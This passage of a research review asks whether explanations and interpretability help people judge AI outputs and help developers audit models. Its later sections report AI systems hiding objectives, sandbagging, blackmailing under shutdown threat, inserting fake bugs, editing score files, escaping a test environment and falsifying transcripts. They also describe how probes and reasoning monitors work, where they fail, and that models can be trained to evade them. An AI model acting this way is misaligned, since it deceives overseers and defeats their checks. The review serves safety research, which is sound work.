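| Explanation, first case | 135 | 35 | 85% | 80% |
| Explanation, second case | 130 | 40 | 85% | 75% |

In the first case, the person accepts 15 more right outputs and 15 more wrong ones, so accuracy stays the same. In the second, the explanations make the person accept half of the outputs they used to reject, both right and wrong. Most of those rejections had been correct, so accuracy falls. A researcher who measured only agreement would report the same success in both cases, even though over-reliance rose from 33% to 58% in the first and to 67% in the second.

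Accuracy can also mislead when the model is much better than the person, because almost any increase in agreement with the model then improves the joint result, even if nobody reads the explanations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found this problem in earlier studies that had reported benefits. In one, people trying to recognise fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the model's help. The model alone was right 87% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every output.

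In medicine, researchers often can't count wrong outputs. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians reviewed four patients' hospital stays in four-hour steps, with an AI suggesting treatments for sepsis. The study examined how visual explanations affected whether clinicians accepted the advice. The task is close to how a model would be used on real clinical sequences, but the best treatment for a given patient is rarely certain, so it is hard to tell from acceptance whether clinicians relied on the right advice.

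### Highlighted words and written reasons

For their own experiment, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the model were about equally good, so that people could not do well by simply following the model. Some of the 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The model was RoBERTa, a transformer. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words that mattered according to LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple model to the original model's outputs for variations of one input. For the logic questions, the explanation was a short argument that the researchers adapted from a test preparation book.

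On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights supporting the answer reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference on book reviews or logic questions either. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the first case of the table. But when the model was wrong about a book review, people did 5% better with highlights than without, perhaps because most of these mistakes were easy to spot.

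With language models, the explanation is usually text that the model writes itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult questions, with answers that the researchers had prepared using real chatbots and attributed to a fictional model called Theta. They varied whether each answer was right, whether it came with supporting details and whether it came with links to sources. The details made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the details contradicted each other, but only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained such contradictions. Links may have worked better than details because they let readers check the answer against something outside the model.

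Visible reasoning has similar problems. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people flawed chains of reasoning and found that higher trust and agreement were associated with fewer detected errors. Trust may have made people careless, but people who miss an error also have less reason for distrust. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting GPT-5's reasoning to 50 people, with a single error inserted into some of the texts. Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. They also mistook correct reasoning for flawed reasoning more often in the formats they preferred. The study is small, but it is a good reason not to choose an explanation format based on what users prefer.

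### Explanations that people can check

To explain these failures, Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the risk of accepting a wrong one, and that in many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. If they are right, explanations should reduce over-reliance when they make checking much easier.

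Five experiments with 731 people tested whether explanations reduce over-reliance, meaning accepting an AI's suggestion when it is wrong. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also drew its path on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The drawn path reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 × 50 squares, where finding the exit alone was hard, but had no noticeable effect in small and medium mazes. Written directions like "left, up, right" were no better than no explanation, because following them took so much effort. Paying people 50 cents per right answer instead of one cent also reduced over-reliance. In the version that made errors easiest to spot, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Over-reliance then fell to zero, though only 15 people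 saw this version.

These experiments refute the idea that people will always over-rely on AI whatever it shows them. But the path in the maze is an unusual explanation, because anyone who can follow it to the exit without crossing a wall knows that the answer is right, however the system found it. A heat map over a review, even a perfectly faithful one, shows only which words the model used, and the reader must still work out whether the review is positive. Lim and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Fok and Weld for the general point that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer. The maze result therefore supports showing people links, worked calculations and other evidence about the answer more than it supports explaining the model. The paths also didn't come from a real model, and the researchers made sure that each one exposed any error.

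### Results from hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments, most of them on decisions. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). Providing explanations with the AI's output made no significant difference, and they suggest that researchers should give this question less attention.

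Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. If so, an explanation may do little to make up for not knowing the subject.

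The null result for explanations is an average over very different tasks and formats, so it could hide conditions in which explanations work. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same data and found more promising results when people received both explanations and feedback on whether their decisions were right. This is plausible because feedback lets people learn what the explanations look like when the model is wrong. But feedback isn't enough to make explanations useful, since Bansal and colleagues gave it after every question and their explanations still didn't help.

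In an October 2026 update covering only generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the studies, and combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, because studies that include explanations may differ in other ways. It also doesn't separate better judgement from greater acceptance, since explanations that merely persuade people will increase the gain if the AI is better than they are.

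### Showing people the inside of the model

In most of these studies, the explanations were highlighted inputs or text. Few experiments have shown people anything from inside a model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a dashboard that would show a chatbot's internal features during a conversation, so that users could spot errors and adjust their trust.

In the largest study, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked about 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate apartment prices with help from a linear regression, which multiplies each property of an apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results. This is not a sequence model, but it is simple enough that its explanation was complete and true. All participants saw the same predictions, but only some saw the fixed numbers.

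People who saw a model with just two inputs were better at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see how the model worked corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

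The later experiments suggest that the numbers had distracted people from the strange apartment. When participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those who could see its workings corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the model's workings nearly disappeared. Even a completely faithful explanation did not make people better at catching errors, though it did not always make them worse.

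Chen and colleagues built TalkTuner, an interface that shows users how a chatbot internally represents their demographic group and lets them change that representation. Users reported more transparency and a better experience, but these reports don't show whether they judged the chatbot's answers any better. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. About half saw a chart of how strongly their instructions activated directions for traits such as empathy and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree). Afterwards, this group trusted the chatbot more, at 5.60 against 5.13 on a seven-point scale, but the change in trust over the session did not differ significantly between the groups, so the effect on trust is uncertain. Those who saw the chart did not revise their instructions more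 often or feel better able to predict unintended behaviour.

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), the same team's second study, reports a better result. After talking to a chatbot for ten minutes, 246 people rated six of its traits. Those who had seen a chart of its activations made errors that were 0.36 standard deviations smaller, and a chart that updated during the conversation worked better than a fixed one. But the researchers measured errors against the same activation scores that the chart displayed, so people who remembered the chart would score well even if it was wrong about the chatbot.

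One participant in that study ignored the chart and gave the chatbot the highest rating for empathy, after replies that seemed supportive. The chatbot's empathy score had been negative throughout the conversation, so the researchers counted the rating as a large error. But the score could just as well have been wrong. The researchers had validated the scores on prompts that another model wrote to express a trait at a given level, not against people's judgements of replies in these conversations.

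None of these experiments measured how many right and wrong outputs people accepted after seeing part of a sequence model's mechanism, so we can't tell from the disappointing results for highlighted words whether mechanistic explanations would help. The apartment study makes me doubt that a full display of the mechanism would help. A specific warning, shown only when an internal signal suggests a problem, seems more promising because it works like the note about the unusual apartment. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* also suggests such warnings, but they need testing on outputs known to be right or wrong.

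### Other reasons to rely on a model, and other reasons to explain it

Some researchers conclude that reliance should depend on tested performance. Atf and Lewis cite Ghassemi and colleagues, who called it "a false hope" that current explanation methods would support decisions about individual patients. Supporters of this view often compare AI with drugs that doctors prescribe because trials show that they work, even when nobody fully understands how. The weakness of the comparison is that a test measures average performance, so a doctor who knows that a model is right 90% of the time still doesn't know whether it is right about the next patient. The model's accuracy may also differ at a hospital with different patients. A confidence score gives some information about the individual case, but it can be badly wrong, especially on unfamiliar inputs. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues,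 adding an explanation to the confidence score brought no further benefit.

In a 2019 paper, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected to explaining opaque models. She argued that a simplified explanation must be wrong for some inputs, because if it always matched the model, we could use the explanation instead. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules. With tables of meaningful data, such as age and number of previous arrests, these are often about as accurate as opaque models. Her argument is strong for many decisions about credit or bail, but weaker for text and speech, where no readable model is nearly as accurate as a transformer. The apartment study tested the kind of model Rudin favours, and ordinary users did not catch more of its errors. This result counts against one hoped-for benefit of readable models, but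 not against Rudin's main point that their explanations cannot misdescribe them.

Others think that people deserve reasons for decisions about them, whether or not giving reasons improves accuracy. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues for a right to explanation because people need to understand how institutions make decisions to plan for them and contest them. On this view, the experiments on reliance study the wrong person, since a loan applicant needs the explanation more than the clerk does. Faithfulness then becomes more important. If a bank tells an applicant that low income caused the refusal when the model actually relied on the postcode, the applicant will contest the wrong reason.

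Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations base on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. A person can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the article's start date. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones the rules that define these high-risk systems to as late as December 2027. It does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, but the right depends on those definitions, so its practical effect before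 then is unclear. The article does not mention the model's internal workings, so an organisation may be able to comply without any of the methods that researchers use to study them.

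## Do explanation methods help developers find and correct faults?

Developers can do more with an explanation than a doctor or a loan applicant can. They can test for a suspected fault on thousands of inputs, retrain the model or delay its release. TimeSHAP, for example, helped Feedzai's team decide to check its fraud model for age bias, but the team could also have found the problem by comparing false alarms across age groups. We need cases in which someone also looked for the fault by testing behaviour alone to find out what explanation methods add.

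### Searching for a planted fault

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden fault, and other people try to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. They taught a model that reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training, have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The hidden fault was that the model exploited these biases in its answers and concealed this from users.

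*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. Access clearly helped, but the game can't show how much the internals contributed, because a team may find the objective by searching the training data for odd passages, without reading any activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. Their AI agents read activations through natural language autoencoders and could identify a planted fault without the training data.

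In another 2025 auditing game, some models deliberately did badly on tests. Auditors could not reliably identify them from behaviour alone, and simple methods of reading the internals were also unreliable. Further training worked better and restored the hidden abilities. However, it also improved some models that had been doing their best, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that they had underperformed on purpose.

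Human auditors can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and they also differ in skill. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) pointed out these problems in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* and replaced the human auditors with AI agents. Sheshadri and colleagues also used AI agents, in a much larger comparison. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into some models with example conversations and into others with invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker method for some and a stronger one for others, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

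An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It could always chat with the model, and at the end it made ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right. The table gives the results for some of the tools.

| Tool in addition to chat | Uses internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 35.5% |
| Many generated texts for the model to continue | no | 58.0% |
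| Many generated prompts that make the model write the user's next message | no | 53.2% |
| Many generated prompts with the first words of the answer fixed | no | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | no | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools each use a second language model to write a large variety of prompts, and none of them examines the internals of the model being tested. Without the second model's help, the agent used the same techniques badly, and its success rate stayed at about 35%.

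The value of the internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target. The next table compares the average of five internal tools with chat alone.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training not to confess | Change in success rate with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | weaker | less than 1 point |
| Documents | stronger | −3.5 points |
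| Conversations | stronger | −3.8 points |

Steering towards honesty lowers these averages. In the first row, the other four internal tools averaged about 51% success, compared with 40% for chat alone, but generated texts reached 87% on the same models.

Internal tools still made a large difference in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 investigations with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features for AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Two of the tools that only generate prompts each led to 15 successes.

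Some of the failures were due to the agent rather than the tools. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder revealed a good clue, features for the format of programming competitions, but the agent followed up with general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might get more from the same evidence. However, these tools may do worse on faults that arise by accident, because training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves traces in its activations that are unusually easy to find.

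The benchmark is strong evidence that access to a model's internals does not necessarily improve an audit. It also shows that plain chat is too weak a baseline, so a team that has built an elaborate internal tool should compare it with an equally elaborate way of questioning the model.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well on a behavioural test only because it recognises the test, and better questions can't easily fix this. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B can separate test prompts from real ones, and that the probes classify current safety tests as tests. The probes show that the model represents the difference, but not that the difference affects its behaviour.

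Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Lindsey's team examined this result by subtracting a direction for test recognition from the model's activations during the run. The rate rose to about 8%, which corrected the false result developers had got from behavioural testing alone. This is probably the clearest case in which work on internals changed what developers knew about a model they were about to release.

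The direction came from the difference between a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda, Engels and colleagues see this simple method more as an application of skills from interpretability research than as an explanation, because nobody had to work out how Sonnet recognises a test.

Gurnee and colleagues later examined one scenario in detail with the Jacobian lens, which lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to write. The model, again Sonnet 4.5, plays an assistant with access to a company's emails. It learns that the executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens listed "leverage" and "blackmail" at the emails about the affair, "survival" and "shutdown" at the shutdown announcement, and "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

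The researchers removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments that express such recognition. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the removal.

| | Model writes that it is being tested | Model attempts blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 71% | 0 of 180 |
| Recognition removed | 3% | 13 of 180 |

The first column shows that in most of the unchanged runs, reading the model's reasoning was enough to tell that it recognised the test. The internal method was still useful because it let the researchers see what the model would do without this recognition. In 93% of the runs without it, the model still refused, usually because it considered blackmail wrong, so its good behaviour did not depend only on knowing that it was in a test.

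Such interventions can have side effects. Directions for "fake" and "false" may also help a model recognize when ordinary text is unreliable, so removing them could make it worse at judging situations in general. Nanda, Engels and colleagues consider ruling out such effects a central difficulty of this work. The 13 attempts show that the model can choose blackmail in this state, but they are a poor estimate of how often it would do so in a real company.

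### What the lens added to other audits

In an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, an auditing agent returned invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model didn't mention them and instead reported made-up progress in interpretability. This behaviour alone could mean that the model had missed the results or was hiding bad news about Anthropic. While the model read the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that it took them for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it retrieves. The auditors already knew what the model had done, and the lens gave them a better explanation of why.

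The same is true of several examples from the audit of Opus 4.6. When the model failed to find a bug, it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model switched to this plan and "fake" as it wrote about adding the bug. In another test, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file containing the scores. The lens showed "manipulation" while the model typed the false numbers. A careful reader of the full transcript could have caught both acts without the lens, which mainly provided evidence that they were not innocent mistakes.

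Screening a model for faults that don't show in its answers is harder. Gurnee and colleagues tried this with two models trained to misbehave. For the first, which had learned to cheat on programming tasks, they compared four stages of training on 40 ordinary coding requests. When the request was to check credit card numbers, the lens listed words such as "code" and "request" in the normal model. In the other three stages it listed "fake", "secretly" and "trick", although nothing in the request suggested deception.

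These words already appeared after the model was trained on invented documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat on real tasks. They became more frequent after reinforcement learning and less frequent after safety training. The lens may therefore have detected what the model had learned about cheating from the documents, as well as a tendency to cheat. The words are a useful warning, but developers could not treat them as proof of misconduct.

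The second was the model from Marks and colleagues' auditing game. At the start of its answers, "reward" and "bias" were among the 25 highest-ranked words at some layers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model, and the logit lens showed neither word in the trained model.

In both studies, the researchers knew the fault and counted words related to it. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have to notice "reward" among ordinary entries such as "chat" and "assistant", and guess what it meant. Nanda, in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, expects the lens to be useful but limited, for example as a source of hypotheses about strange behaviour during an audit. A fair next test would be to give the lens to auditors who don't know the fault and compare their results with those of auditors who can only generate prompts.

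### Correcting what they find

Subtracting a direction for test recognition makes a test more informative but does not correct the model's faults. To correct a fault, developers usually change the training data or train the model further. Nanda, Engels and colleagues acknowledge that these ordinary methods are often enough. The studies of fact editing showed that finding where a model uses information may not help developers choose where to change it.

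One experiment used a theory about a model's internals to design a new kind of training. Gurnee and colleagues had concluded that a model's silent reasoning uses representations of things it might say. If so, training a model to talk about honesty when interrupted should also affect its reasoning when it isn't interrupted. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on 10,000 tasks and interrupted each one at a random turn with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They then trained the model on a suitable answer, but not on its earlier work.

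The model behaved better on uninterrupted tasks, although the training contained no examples of better behaviour on them. The lens now showed words such as "honest" and "integrity" during those tasks, and removing these representations undid most of the improvement. This is better evidence than the improvement alone, because the researchers had predicted both the effect and how it would occur. The theory led to a successful correction, but it may not have been necessary, because someone who knew nothing about the model's internals might have arrived at the same training by asking the model to reflect on its principles.

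### Probes as monitors

Audits take place before release or after an incident, but monitoring has to cover every conversation, so the amount of computation matters much more. A probe adds little because the model has already computed the activations. In Llama 3.3 70B, each activation vector has 8,192 entries, so a linear probe needs 8,192 multiplications per token. Running the model takes about 70 billion per token, and having a second model of that size read the conversation would take about 70 billion more.

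False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose that 100 out of a million conversations are harmful, and that a probe catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It flags 90 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its alarms are false. A slower and more accurate system can then check only these 10,089 conversations instead of all million, but it can't catch the ten harmful ones that the probe missed.

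Developers combine probes with other monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as layer 0 of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews behaviour, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and people. In 2026, Anthropic described a similar combination designed to block requests for dangerous help. Probes and other changes cut the computation needed to run the system to about one-fortieth of its predecessor's.

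Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes the company now uses in Gemini. They found that probes trained on short inputs often failed on long ones. This can happen when scores are averaged over the whole conversation. If each of the 50 tokens in a harmful passage scores 10 and the other 49,950 tokens score 0, the average is only 0.01. Taking the highest average over any short stretch of text avoids this dilution.

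Developers can also use probes to monitor the model itself for faults. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they cheat to get a high score, and that probes can detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so an independent comparison would be more persuasive.

These monitors are the most widely used result of research on internals, but they explain very little. A linear probe returns a number, and the developer still has to find out what the model did and why. The monitor can be useful even if the model doesn't use the information that the probe detects, as long as the signal stays reliable. An unused signal is more likely to become unreliable after further training, though, because nothing in the model depends on it.

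### Reading what the model writes

Most current language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, the chain of thought, is much easier to read than activations, and another language model can check it.

The text a model generates is also part of its memory. Through the key-value cache, a result from layer 40 can reach later tokens only at the layers above 40. If the model writes the result down, later tokens can use it from the first layer on. A calculation with too many steps for one pass through the layers can therefore continue over many tokens.

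Researchers can edit this written memory directly. Suppose a model has to work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and writes 21, then 42. We change 42 to 44 and let it continue. If it answers 51, it used the written number. If it answers 49, it probably got the result from somewhere other than the written step. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues made similar changes to models' written reasoning and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks.

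An incident in July 2026 is a good argument for reading a model's written reasoning. AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitor of written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

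The investigation also depended on text. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to falsify these transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed better ones. Henry searched METR's and OpenAI's reports for activations or interpretability and found no mention of either. METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't either. The incident therefore can't show whether examining the model's internals would have revealed more.

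### Is the written reasoning faithful?

"Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability" (Barez et al., 2025) argues that a model's written reasoning is often convincing but omits or misrepresents what led to the answer, and that researchers should not treat it as an explanation without further evidence. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers add a hint to a question, select the cases where the hint changes the model's answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases.

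Zaman and Srivastava replied that these tests don't distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. A short text can't contain everything that happens in a transformer, so it may describe part of the process correctly and omit the hint. Many of the texts that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures, more than half in some models. When models could use more tokens, the share of reasoning that mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings. They also found that a hint could influence the answer through the written steps even when those steps did not mention it.

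The distinction is right, but its importance depends on what the reader needs. Someone who wants to follow a proof can accept an incomplete text as long as the model used the steps it contains. A safety monitor looks for one particular fact, such as the model's intention to cheat, and fails if the text omits that fact, even if everything else in it is true.

In the study that introduced attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found a case where the model's written reasoning misrepresented how it reached its answer. They asked it to multiply the cosine of a large number by five and round the result down, and told it they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that five times 0.8 is 4. According to the graph, it got 0.8 by working backwards from the suggested answer. A reader could not tell this from the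 text, which looks like an ordinary calculation.

A behavioural test could have raised the same suspicion. If we suggest 3 instead of 4 and the model writes that the cosine is about 0.6, it can't have calculated the cosine. *Did the Model Use That?* checks models' own accounts in a similar way. Such tests need no access to the model's activations, but they don't show how it arrived at its number, and the tester has to think of the right change without the help the graph can give.

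Written reasoning is most trustworthy when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing, but this protection may be weakening. According to Lindsey, Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less suitable for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Training can also weaken the protection, because a model penalised for what it writes in its reasoning may learn to leave that content out without changing what it does.

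### What the laboratories have concluded

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have changed how they work on interpretability. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and had turned to "pragmatic interpretability". They were disappointed by the field's progress. Sparse autoencoders still left out part of the activations, self-repair made ablations hard to interpret, and most methods worked poorly on agents that reason and act over long periods.

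Their new rule is to begin with a task whose result they can measure, such as finding a planted goal, and to try the simplest methods first, including prompting the model and reading its chain of thought. They spent much of 2024 reducing the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders, and now think they learned far more from testing whether the autoencoders were useful. They still value autoencoders for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

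In the Alignment Forum discussion of *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, one critic objected that important discoveries rarely come from people who demand a practical benefit within ten years, citing Newton and Darwin. Another participant replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The two views are compatible for the field as a whole, since some groups can do basic research while others look for applications. Nanda, Engels and colleagues also describe complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several and do not want everyone to stop pursuing it.

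Anthropic's change, which Lindsey described a year later, came more from need than from disappointment. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and developers want to know why. Lindsey's team now helps investigate such incidents. It also works on monitoring activations and studies how training will affect later behaviour.

Neither announcement measures how much safer any model has become. Barez and colleagues ask in the abstract of their survey whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They are unsure whether current methods suit the serious failures that behavioural tests miss, and they present research on mechanisms as one approach among many. The risks they list for this research include methods that fail once a model is in use, attackers who exploit published research, and the loss of other safety work that the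 same money and people could have done.

### Faults that nobody looked for

A tool can give developers false confidence by reporting faults that do not exist, as well as by finding none. In experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they did not have. The investigating agents followed these false leads and missed the real behaviour.

When a method finds no fault, the result is harder to check. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour might not pass through the representations that the Jacobian lens reads, just as their model could continue a Spanish text without using those representations. Probes detect only what their developers collected examples of. Researchers have also shown that models can be trained so that such monitors miss what they are meant to detect.

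Auditing games measure how often a method finds the faults that researchers thought to plant, so a high score may not carry over to other faults. In a recent game, Anthropic planted more realistic faults by training three models to sabotage the company. The models delete data, damage code or give unhelpful answers, but generally only when Anthropic's own staff use them. An audit that imitates ordinary customers would probably miss the sabotage, whether it examines answers or activations, because nothing would trigger it. The models are still an easy case, because Anthropic did not train them to hide the sabotage or evade an audit.
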